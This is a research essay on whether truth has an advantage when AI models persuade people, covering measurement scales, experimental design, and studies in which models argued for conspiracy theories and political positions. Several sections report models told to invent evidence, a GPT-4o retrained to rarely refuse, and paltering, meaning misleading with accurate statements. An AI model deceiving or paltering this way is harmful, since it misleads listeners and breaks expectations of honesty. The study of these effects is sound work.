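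But the correction depends on someone exposing the mistake. In many persuasion experiments, a listener meets each persuader only once and learns the right answer only afterwards, if at all, so a persuader loses nothing by sounding certain. Repeated conversations may help a little, since the listeners in Jones and colleagues' study seemed to grow suspicious of persuaders who kept arguing for false answers. On moral questions, nobody can announce the right answer, so an overconfident speaker could sound certain indefinitely without being caught.

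Language models can easily produce long, confident answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

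Stated certainty can help listeners find the truth if the model reports it honestly, which a model arguing for an assigned answer doesn't do.

### How good writing can cancel a truth advantage

Comparing persuaders on both sides removes most of the effect of repetition, fluency and confidence if the sides are matched on all three. These influences become a serious problem when one side repeats itself more, writes better or sounds surer than the other.

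Suppose each listener's impression of an argument varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and she adopts the persuader's answer if her impression is above zero. The average impression is 0 for arguments for the false answer and 0.4 for arguments for the true answer, because some listeners notice that the reasons for the true answer are better. The true side then succeeds 65.5% of the time and the false side 50%, a truth advantage of 15.5 points.

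Next, we assume that good writing strengthens the impression an argument makes without improving its reasons. We can borrow the size of this increase from the illusory truth effect, using either Ye and colleagues' corrected estimate of 0.37 or the 0.53 that Dechêne and colleagues found when comparing repeated statements with new ones.

| Effect of good writing | True side succeeds | False side succeeds | Truth advantage |
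|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 points |
| 0.37 for both sides | 77.9% | 64.4% | 13.5 points |
| 0.37 for the false side only | 65.5% | 64.4% | 1.1 points |
| 0.53 for the false side only | 65.5% | 70.2% | −4.7 points |

Persuasion succeeds much more often when both sides write well, but the truth advantage changes little. If only the false side writes well, the advantage almost disappears or turns negative, even though listeners are as sensitive to reasons as before. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has established that good writing has as large an effect as repetition. If its effect were as small as that of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment (0.13), the truth advantage would still be about 10 points.

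Uneven writing quality can also create a misleading truth advantage. If a language model writes better when it argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and that answer is usually right, true answers will win more often even if listeners ignore the reasons.

Chance differences in writing quality can distort the result even if neither side writes better on average. Suppose writing quality varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, on the same scale as before. If a researcher uses one text for each side, the text for the true answer will make the better average impression only about 61% of the time. Recruiting more readers won't help, because they would all read the same two texts. Using ten texts for each side raises the figure to about 81%.

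Flattery or a large number of factual claims could distort the comparison in the same way. One good safeguard is to use the same text on both sides of the comparison, as Trouche and colleagues did with the Linda puzzle. Length, polish and confident tone are then identical, so they can't explain why the argument persuades more readers when it is valid.

### Warnings and accuracy prompts

There is only weak evidence that warning people that some of what they are about to read is false reduces the illusory truth effect. Across the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.34 when researchers gave a warning before people first saw the statements and 0.44 when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect was about the same with a warning just before people judged the statements (0.38) as without one (0.37). Early warnings may still have a modest benefit,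 because some individual experiments found that they help and the pooled studies also differed in other ways. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the effect either.

Asking people to judge whether each statement is true when they first see it works much better. The effect was 0.10 in studies that did this, compared with 0.42 in studies that gave people an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were, and 0.47 in studies where people only read or listened. One explanation is that the question leads people to use what they know before the statement feels familiar. But the benefit seems to wear off after about two days, and it probably depends on people knowing something relevant.

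Telling people which statements are false can reverse the effect of repetition, so that they judge repeated falsehoods less true than new statements. Delayed feedback had the largest effect (−1.12), and cues that a source was unreliable also worked well (−0.73). Labelling statements as false did little (0.04). Each estimate rests on few results, from five for labels to 16 for source cues.

An important difference between these remedies for the truth advantage test is that telling people which statements are false requires an answer key, which a researcher has for a quiz but not for a disputed moral question. On any question, though, a researcher can ask people to judge each claim as they meet it. This should make repetition matter less, but that alone wouldn't make people better at recognising a good argument.

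## How to compare persuasion toward true and false answers fairly

Even when both sides write equally well, it can be hard to say which one persuaded more. Suppose 70% of a group would answer a question correctly on their own. After a persuader argues for the true answer, 85% are right, and after a persuader argues for the false answer, only 40% are. The false side moved accuracy by 30 points and the true side by 15, but the false side also had more people to persuade. The true side persuaded half of the 30% who were wrong to begin with, while the false side persuaded 43% of the 70% who were right, so by this measure the true side did slightly better.

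*Headroom* is how far a belief can move in the direction argued for before it reaches the end of the scale. The true side had 30 points of headroom in this example and the false side had 70.

Researchers also often compare odds. The odds of a right answer are the share of people who are right divided by the share who are wrong, so 70% correct means odds of 2.33 to 1. Truthful persuasion multiplied those odds by 2.43, and deceptive persuasion divided them by 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors, 0.89 and 1.25, are the sizes of the *log-odds* shifts. Deceptive persuasion is still stronger on this scale, though by a smaller ratio than in raw points.

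The same thing happens with real data. The table applies the three scales to Liu and colleagues' quiz results, including a follow-up study that used the model DeepSeek v3. In the last three columns, the first figure is for truthful persuasion and the second for deceptive persuasion.

| Persuader | Correct alone | After truthful persuasion | After deceptive persuasion | Shift in points | Share of headroom | Shift in log-odds |
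|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 85% | 40% | 15 and 30 | 50% and 43% | 0.89 and 1.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 12.2 and 15.1 | 41% and 22% | 0.69 and 0.65 |
| Human partners | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 7.8 and 7.8 | 26% and 11% | 0.41 and 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 8.3 and 17.5 | 34% and 23% | 0.51 and 0.80 |

Truthful persuasion never has the larger effect in percentage points, but it always does as a share of headroom. In log-odds, truthful and deceptive persuasion have similar effects for Claude and human partners, while deception has the larger effect for DeepSeek. To give truthful persuasion more room, Liu and colleagues suggest using questions that about half of people get right. At 50% accuracy, truthful and deceptive persuasion have the same headroom, so whichever has the larger effect on one scale has the larger effect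 on all three.

The problem gets worse near the ends of the scale. If 98% of a group already know the answer, even a perfect argument for it can add only 2 points. This is a *ceiling effect*. Similarly, a very low starting belief can hide the effect of repetition. Ceiling effects also occur in individual ratings. A listener who is 90% sure of the true answer can gain at most 10 points of confidence but can lose 90.

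### The economists' persuasion rate

Economists who study advertising and elections also have to allow for people who already agree with the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, reviewed this research using the *persuasion rate*, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and don't already do what it asks. The formula, as a proportion, is

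f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would take that action without any message. Researchers who can't observe y_0 use y_C instead.

A small rise in turnout can reflect a high persuasion rate. Suppose that a campaign posts reminders to vote and turnout rises by 1 point. If only 10% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 80% would have voted anyway, then only 2% of the group both received a reminder and needed persuading. Half of them responded, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

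In a chat experiment, every listener receives the message, so the persuasion rate is the increase in the share choosing the promoted answer, divided by the headroom. In the worked example, the share choosing the false answer rose from 30% to 60%, which gives a rate of 30/70, or 43%.

The choice of measure can reverse comparisons outside the laboratory too. In a field experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. Purchases rose by 5% among frequent buyers and by 14% among less frequent ones. But the persuasion rate, which was based on how many customers bought anything, was 7.0% for the frequent buyers and 4.3% for the others.

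The formula gives the true share of people persuaded only if the message pushes nobody the other way. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the probability that someone would do what the message asks after receiving it, given that she wouldn't have done so without it. Suppose that in the worked example the truthful persuader caused 5 people in every 100 to abandon the right answer. To reach 85%, he must then have won over 20 of the 30 who were wrong, so the true rate is 67%, not the 50% the formula gives. Economists call this effect *backlash*, and if there is any, the formula gives only a lower limit.

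Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, also use a reverse rate, which is the share of people agreeing with the message afterwards who wouldn't have agreed without it. If there is no backlash in the worked example, the reverse rate is 18% for truthful persuasion (15 of the 85 people who end up right) and 50% for deceptive persuasion (30 of the 60 who end up wrong).

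### When each scale is the right one

Raw points are the right measure of practical consequences. Among 100 people like those in the example, 15 more end up right when this persuader argues for the truth, and 30 more end up wrong when it argues for the falsehood.

To apply a result from one set of questions to another, researchers need a scale on which the effect stays the same when the starting point changes. Doctors have a similar problem when they apply trial results to patients with different risks. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should choose the scale based on how the treatment works. It builds on a 1958 proposal by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, which amounts to dividing an increase in risk by the share of people who would otherwise have avoided the outcome. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), researchers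 in fields including entomology, psychology and philosophy have independently rediscovered her ideas.

One of Huitfeldt and colleagues' examples is penicillin, which can cause a severe allergic reaction in people with some hidden susceptibility. Suppose two groups contain the same share of susceptible people, but one has more allergic reactions from other causes. If susceptibility is unrelated to those other causes, then in both groups penicillin will affect the same share of those who would otherwise have had no reaction. Similarly, the share of headroom that persuasion uses will stay constant if each listener who disagrees with the persuader has the same chance of switching, however many others disagree.

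An argument that multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the starting odds, always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A perfectly rational listener responds to a piece of evidence this way, so log-odds work well for measuring one person's confidence. They work less well for measuring the share of a group who are right, because when members start with different degrees of confidence, the factor for the group usually differs from the factor for each member.

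An experiment can help decide between the scales. Suppose researchers try the procedure that raised accuracy from 70% to 85% on a harder question that 40% get right. If the shift in points stays the same, 55% will then be right. If the shift in log-odds stays the same, 62% will be, and if the share of headroom gained stays the same, 70% will be. The shift in points can't be constant in general, because adding 15 points to a group at 90% would bring it to 105%.

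The share of headroom is the most natural scale for testing whether truth has an advantage, because it measures how often each side persuades someone who disagrees. But if truth has an advantage on one scale but not on others, the conclusion depends on assumptions about how persuasion works that few experiments check.

### Which way accuracy moves when a procedure favours truth

A procedure can win people over to the truth more readily than to falsehood and still make a group less accurate. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that one round of the procedure turns right, and *b* the share of right answers that it turns wrong. If a share *p* of the group is right beforehand, the share who are right afterwards is

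p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Accuracy stops changing when the procedure corrects as many people as it misleads, so that (1 − *p*)*a* = *pb*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point, *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If each round of persuasion corrects 30% of the people who are wrong (a = 0.30) and misleads 10% of those who are right (b = 0.10), accuracy moves toward a break-even point of 75%, closing 40% of the remaining gap each round. A group that starts at 50% rises to 60%, then to 66%. A group that starts at 90% falls to 84%, then to about 80%, even though a is three times b. In a group of 100 with 90 right answers, the first round misleads 9 people and corrects only 3 of the other 10. Accuracy rises only if a/b is larger than the odds of a right answer at the start, which are nine to one for a group at 90%.

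If each listener in the worked example meets a persuader who is equally likely to argue for either side, accuracy after one round is the average of 85% and 40%, or 62.5%. If the shares of headroom stay the same in later rounds, accuracy settles at 0.50/(0.50 + 0.43), or 54%. The true side persuades a slightly larger share of the listeners who disagree with it, but not nearly enough to raise the accuracy of a group that starts at 70%.

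This also explains what the raw shifts mean. Liu and colleagues' human partners raised and lowered accuracy equally, so the break-even point equaled the quiz takers' starting accuracy of 70.2%. For Claude the break-even point was about 66%, and listeners who heard it argue a randomly chosen side ended up slightly less accurate on average than people who took the quiz alone.

### What dividing by headroom leaves out

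The *prior plausibility* of an answer is how believable listeners find it before anyone argues for it. True answers usually have more of it because they fit other things people know. Dividing by headroom corrects for more people starting out right, but not for any difference in how firmly people hold right and wrong answers.

Take the group that started at 90%, and suppose that 60 people in every 100 know why the answer is right and never change their minds. Another 30 guessed right and 10 guessed wrong, and the procedure makes 30% of these guessers switch, whichever answer they hold. One round misleads 9 people and corrects 3, just as before. Truth again seems to have a three-to-one advantage, yet among the people who can change their minds it has none. (With repeated use, accuracy would settle at 80% instead of 75%, because half of the 40 guessers would be right.)

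Whether this should count as a truth advantage depends on what we want to use it for. The 60 people resist a false argument because of what they already know. This protection would disappear on a question where nobody knows why the true answer is true, so a researcher who wants to extend the result to disputed questions has to find out how much of the advantage comes from prior knowledge. One way is to compare the effect of the conversation with the effect of a bare statement of the answer, as Jones and colleagues did with their hints.

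The result also depends on which wrong answers the researcher chooses. In an experiment with two options, the false answer may be anything from a silly filler to the mistake that nearly everybody makes. Researchers who want lively discussions tend to choose puzzles with tempting wrong answers, where anyone arguing for the true answer has to overcome the listener's intuition. The true answer may be easier to defend in a trivia quiz with arbitrary wrong answers. We can't learn from either set of questions how strong the best false answer to a moral question would be. Drawing the questions from an existing source by a fixed rule helps, as does reporting results separately for questions that most people get right and those that most get wrong.

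People's confidence also varies by chance from one occasion to the next. If researchers pick the questions on which a listener sounded surest, some will be ones on which she happened to sound surer than usual, and her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody talks to her. This is *regression toward the mean*. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on questions chosen for high confidence fell from 91% to 86% after the conversations. The average across all questions was about 64%. If 80% of the variation in ratings is stable and the rest is chance, we would expect the next rating to be 64 + 0.8 × (91 − 64), or about 86%, without any conversation. On the question with the lowest initial confidence, 21%, we would expect a rise only to about 30% under the same assumption, so regression can't explain most of the jump to 76%.

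Regression to the mean can favour either truthful or deceptive persuaders. Someone who is confidently wrong about a question that most people get right may have misread it, and might correct herself on a second reading. If she has just talked to a truthful persuader, he will get the credit. On a question that most people get wrong, someone who happened to pick the right answer might switch to a wrong one without being persuaded, and a deceptive persuader could get the credit.

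### Persuaders who give up, and persuaders who believe what they argue

Some persuaders abandon a false position during the conversation, and others never argue for it at all. In the data from Jones and colleagues, models that conceded persuaded 8% of the listeners who had disagreed with them, compared with 71% for models that didn't. In another 5.4% of conversations on the false side and 1.5% on the true side, models neither argued for the assigned answer nor openly reversed themselves.

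These failures lower the false side's success rate, which is fair when a model gives up because the listener has refuted it or because the false position is too hard to defend coherently. But a model may also give up because its developer trained it not to mislead people, and that kind of "truth advantage" would disappear with a more obedient model. About a fifth of the models' concessions came in their first message, when the listener had sent only an opening remark, so the listener's objections can't explain most of these early concessions.

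Dropping the conversations in which the model concedes creates the opposite bias. Suppose that 100 listeners hear arguments for a false answer. Twenty of them understand the question well and never switch, and 60% of the others do, so the false side wins over 48 people. If the model concedes to half of the 20 and the researcher drops those conversations, the success rate rises from 48% to 53% only because some of the listeners who were hardest to fool are no longer counted. The true side will have few concessions to drop.

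Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the listener and the model's record of being right or wrong couldn't explain the outcome. Models succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones, a statistically significant advantage. Dropping 12 conversations with concessions reduced the advantage in log-odds from 0.55 to 0.43, just short of significance. The researchers suggest treating 0.43 as a lower limit.

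The true answer is also often the one that the persuader would have given unprompted. To separate the two, researchers need persuaders who argue for the true answer to questions they got wrong and for false answers they believed. Human persuaders provide both cases, and Jones and colleagues assigned them positions that contradicted their own first answers 48% of the time. On the last question in each session, persuaders who had first answered correctly succeeded 56% of the time when arguing for the true answer and 26% when arguing for the false one. Those who had first answered incorrectly succeeded 74% and 43% of the time. The truth advantage was 30 points in the first group and 31 in the second, which suggests that it didn't depend on the persuader already knowing the answer. But there were only 123 of these conversations, split across the four combinations.

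The check is harder with language models because they can answer most quiz questions correctly. Researchers could look for questions the model gets wrong, or use forecasts and wait for the outcome, which is unavailable to both the model and the listener during the conversation.

### Design remedies

Researchers can deal with most of these problems when they design the experiment:

- **Random direction on the same question.** If chance decides which answer the persuader defends, differences between questions and between listeners can't explain the result.
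- **Ratings before and after.** Knowing each listener's answer and confidence beforehand lets researchers count conversions in both directions, including backlash, instead of only the net change.
- **Questions that about half of people get right.** This gives both sides equal headroom. Researchers can find such questions by testing them on other people first, as Jones and colleagues did.
- **Listeners who start uncertain.** A person who is 50% sure can move equally far either way. The study in which a model promoted conspiracy theories used listeners who were uncertain about the theory.
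- **Control conversations.** Some listeners should answer twice with an unrelated chat in between, which shows how much answers change through regression and guessing.
- **Analysis with and without persuaders who broke their instructions.** The two results show how much the conclusion depends on them.

Liu and colleagues had a control group that took the quiz alone, but they didn't record what the other participants believed before each chat. Jones and colleagues recorded answers before and after advice but had no group that answered twice without it, so they used each listener's confidence to estimate how often that listener would have switched by chance.

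Randomly assigning the persuader to argue for the true or false answer isn't enough if each listener meets the same persuader repeatedly, because the listener can learn to distrust it. Over Liu and colleagues' ten-question quizzes, agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question and agreement with its right answers by less than half a point, so the gap between them widened by roughly 10 points from the first question to the last. Giving each listener only one conversation, or analysing only first conversations, avoids this problem.

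Some of the remedies also conflict. A question that half of people get right doesn't guarantee uncertain listeners, because the group may be divided between people who are certain of opposite answers. And uncertain listeners may know too little to notice what is wrong with a false argument, which would fit Jones and colleagues' data, where the truth advantage grew with listeners' confidence. An experiment that recruits only uncertain people might therefore find no advantage even if the procedure helps people who know something about the subject.

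In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to give both sides equal room to change the minds of confident listeners. The final persuader always disagreed with the listener, who was equally likely to be right or wrong. But the true side then argued about questions that listeners had confidently got wrong, and the false side about questions they had confidently got right, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning persuaders to the true or false answer on the same question avoids this, but some listeners will already agree with their persuader and so can't be converted. Researchers can combine the two approaches by assigning answers at random and comparing only listeners who disagreed with their persuader beforehand, matched for confidence.

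## Experiments on conspiracy theories and politics

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed, and the model replied with evidence against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. The model only argued against the theories, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it persuaded people because its conclusions were true or would have done equally well arguing for the theories.

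Costello and a larger team have since tested persuasion both toward and away from belief in conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. People typically sent the model four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

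The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to rarely refuse requests. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the team told the model it could invent evidence. In the third, the standard model had to use only accurate arguments. The fourth, which the team added to the paper in July 2026, used four leading models from different companies, again with permission to invent evidence. The table gives the average change in belief, in points, for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow its instructions.

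| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.55 | −10.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two experiments found no detectable truth advantage. In the fourth, Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive arguing for the conspiracy theory, and Gemini was more persuasive arguing against it. Averaged over those three models, belief rose by 20.1 points when they argued for the theory and fell by 20.3 points when they argued against it.

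Making more false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When they argued for a theory, fact-checking software rated 88.6% of Gemini's supporting claims false, 82.1% of Grok's and 40.7% of Claude's, yet Claude changed beliefs the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also followed its instructions less often than Claude (in 88% of conversations, compared with 97%).

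The experiments deliberately used listeners who were unsure, so they provide little evidence about firm believers, or about people who already know that a theory is false and might resist more, as confident listeners did in Jones and colleagues' study.

The study may also have counted some true theories as false. Participants picked the theories themselves, and the team treated the case against each one as the true side. That works well for the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but some participants chose the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, and experts still disagree about that one. If one theory in ten were in fact true, and truth had the same advantage on all of them, the measured advantage would be 20% too small. An error of that size could make a small truth advantage hard to detect, but not a large one.

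### Very large changes of mind

In all four experiments, more people changed their rating by a very large amount, such as 40 points or more, when the model argued against the theory than when it argued for it. The average changes were about equal in most of these comparisons, so the case for the theory must have moved more people by moderate amounts. An average fall of 12 points could come from 100 people each dropping 12, or from 10 dropping 50 and 90 dropping about 8.

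Costello's team suggests that truth may have an advantage in these larger, more consequential changes of belief. One plausible reason is that a model arguing against a theory sometimes has a fact that settles the matter for a particular person, while a model arguing for it can usually only add grounds for suspicion. But part of the difference may be that beliefs had more room to fall than to rise, since the average starting belief in the third experiment was a little above 50. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. Comparing only people who started the same distance from each end of the scale would separate these explanations.

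### What the truth constraint changes

A *truth constraint* is an instruction or training that limits a persuader to accurate statements. In the third experiment, the team told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments while also aiming to persuade. Under this constraint, it argued against conspiracy theories about as effectively as before, but its effect when arguing for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.55.

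This happened partly because the model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory, and partly because it argued less well when it continued. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

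For the overall average to be +4.55, the conversations in which the model did promote the theory must have raised belief by about 7.8 points, about 4 fewer than the standard model achieved. The conversations in which the model switched sides lowered the average by about 3 more. So weaker persuasion accounts for a little over half of the drop. The team attributes most of the drop to the model's failure to comply, which seems to overstate its effect, although my estimate is rough because the standard model may not have complied every time either.

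Dropping the conversations in which the model switched sides would bias the comparison, as dropping concessions does. So for each conversation the team also worked out whether the model would have complied if told to argue the other way, and compared only those in which it would have argued for either side. The constrained model was still 3.1 points less persuasive when it argued for the theory. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the team hadn't registered the analysis in advance.

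When the model switches sides, the truth advantage comes from its training and may not carry over to questions it gets wrong. If it argues less well because few true statements support a false conclusion, the asymmetry is closer to the one Alexander claimed for logical debate. The experiment can't rule out a more mundane explanation, that a model told to be accurate hedges more when it assigns a low probability to the conclusion it is defending.

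GPT-5.2's results show how much a persuader's training can affect such an experiment. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to persuade of it. Comparing the two conditions without reading the conversations would show a very large truth advantage for GPT-5.2, but that would be almost no evidence of whether listeners can resist a false argument. The other three models also had their developers' usual safeguards, but these had little effect.

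### Accurate statements, false conclusions

Under the truth constraint, the model could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, mostly by *paltering*, or misleading with true statements. For example, someone arguing that the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 could truthfully say that in 1962 the country's military chiefs proposed staging attacks to justify invading Cuba. This sounds like evidence if they leave out that the plan was rejected and has no connection with 2001.

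The team had software break each conversation into individual factual claims and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, most of the claims supporting conspiracy theories were accurate, even when the model had permission to lie. With the unguarded model, 26.5% of the claims made for a theory scored below 40, compared with 11.8% of those made against one. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, close to the averages for all pro-conspiracy conversations.

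So we can't infer much about whether a conclusion is true from whether each statement is, which is why the team distinguishes between an argument's "local" and "global" truth. The comparison isn't controlled, since nobody randomly assigned accuracy to conversations, and some theories may have more true material that seems to support them. But it suggests that a model can be persuasive without making many false statements.

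This limits what a truth constraint can do for a reflection procedure. A fact-checker can strike out an invented letter or a made-up statistic, but catching paltering requires knowing which other facts are relevant and noticing that they are missing. Rand made the same point about political persuasion in an AIhub article, saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A lone persuader has no reason to supply the missing facts, though an opponent might.

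### Posts, corrections and ratings

Arguments for the true conclusion did much better when Costello's team asked people what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the models argued for the theory, Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in its favour by only 8.8 and 8.5 points, neither quite statistically significant, and Gemini's effect was smaller still. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, the case against the theory shifted posts about three times as much as the case for it.

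It's unclear whether this asymmetry reflects an ability to recognise truth. It was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved toward the model's position, so something other than belief was influencing what they would post. The team thinks people are cautious about sharing content that may be false, partly because it can damage their reputation. If so, they would also hesitate to share a theory that was disreputable but true. Participants only imagined posting, because the team considered it unethical to have them publish anything. The finding may still matter for what circulates online, where false beliefs do more harm when people repeat them.

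Corrections also favoured true conclusions. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read that the model might have used false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down.

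The order of events matters because people who learn that a persuader was told to mislead them have good reason to discount everything it said. Corrections can undo the damage, which is encouraging, but they depend on knowing which side was deceptive, as the correcting model did.

The paper contradicts itself on how listeners felt about the model. According to its abstract and discussion, people found the model more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and trusted AI more afterwards. But in the pooled analysis of conversations in which the models complied, covering all four experiments, participants rated models that argued against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher, and the difference in trust was smaller (0.09) but in the same direction. Either the fourth experiment reversed the earlier pattern or one of the passages has the direction wrong. Until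 this is resolved, the ratings aren't good evidence that people prefer being misled, or that they can tell when it is happening.

Participants who trusted AI more before the conversation moved further in whichever direction the model argued, and frequent AI users moved less. This fits the account of epistemic vigilance in which listeners check the source as well as the claim, but this kind of trust helps a deceptive persuader as much as a truthful one.

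### Political persuasion and the accuracy of statements

Experimenters can't check whether a conclusion about how high taxes should be or who should be president is true, so political experiments can't measure a truth advantage. The experiments can still show whether the statements that persuade people are accurate.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. To balance left and right, the researchers had GPT-4o write two liberal and two conservative positions on each topic for much of the list. They measured people's agreement with the position afterwards on a 0–100 scale and compared it with that of a control group that hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

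The researchers also tried to make the models more persuasive. One method used a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations, to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In the open models, this method raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

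A simpler method was to tell the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. This was the most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tried, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It scored 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version thought to be the same size, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

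The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Training the open models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using every technique for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average model. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. A listener would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 from the average model.

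The inaccurate claims seem mostly to have accompanied a larger number of claims rather than to have been persuasive themselves. Across all the experimental conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had allowed for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction. But this was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* includes the line that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". The conspiracy experiments support that better than the political ones, because the models' false claims were far more common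 in them.

Both sets of experiments suggest that models persuade by supplying a large amount of apparently factual material, which listeners can't check during the conversation. This is a bad sign for the second step of the truth advantage test, which uses questions with no known answer. If persuaders improve by adding more claims, the results could depend on how much plausible material each side can produce, rather than on anyone weighing it.

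### Experiments on voters

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned the model to support one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, with 2,306 people, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. The gaps in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that Americans inclined to vote for Trump moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with a model that supported her.

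The researchers then had some of the models avoid facts and evidence, and the gap shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Effects were larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those the model urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. Presumably many of them had thought less about psychedelics than about the presidential candidates.

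Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the warning didn't prevent persuasion. But it also makes the experiments unlike everyday politics, where people may not expect persuasion or may never start such a conversation.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) observe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, their commentary on the experiments, that the models' factual claims were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. They attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". A truth constraint of this kind can therefore fail even without paltering, because a model can follow the instruction and still repeat its factual errors.

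These results don't show that the right-wing positions are wrong. The text a model learned from may contain fewer good arguments for them, or fewer accurate ones. People can also defend a good policy with wrong figures or a bad policy with accurate ones.

Comparing how many people each side persuaded does not help either. In Poland, the researchers asked about both rounds of the presidential election. For the first round, talking to a model that supported the liberal Rafał Trzaskowski rather than one that supported his conservative rival, Karol Nawrocki, raised Trzaskowski's vote share by 9.5 points. The reverse comparison raised Nawrocki's by 6.3 points. For the run-off between the two men, the gains were 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki. The margins of error overlap, so the change in which side gained more may be due to chance. But someone who treated the more persuasive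 side as the better supported would have favoured Trzaskowski on the first question and Nawrocki on the second, based on the same conversations.

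## Debates judged by people

In the conspiracy and election experiments, each listener heard from one persuader, and nobody pointed out what that persuader left out. In a *debate*, two persuaders argue for opposing answers, and the listener, called the *judge*, decides which answer is right. If an opponent helps the true side more than the false side, truth should have a larger advantage in a debate than in a conversation with one persuader.

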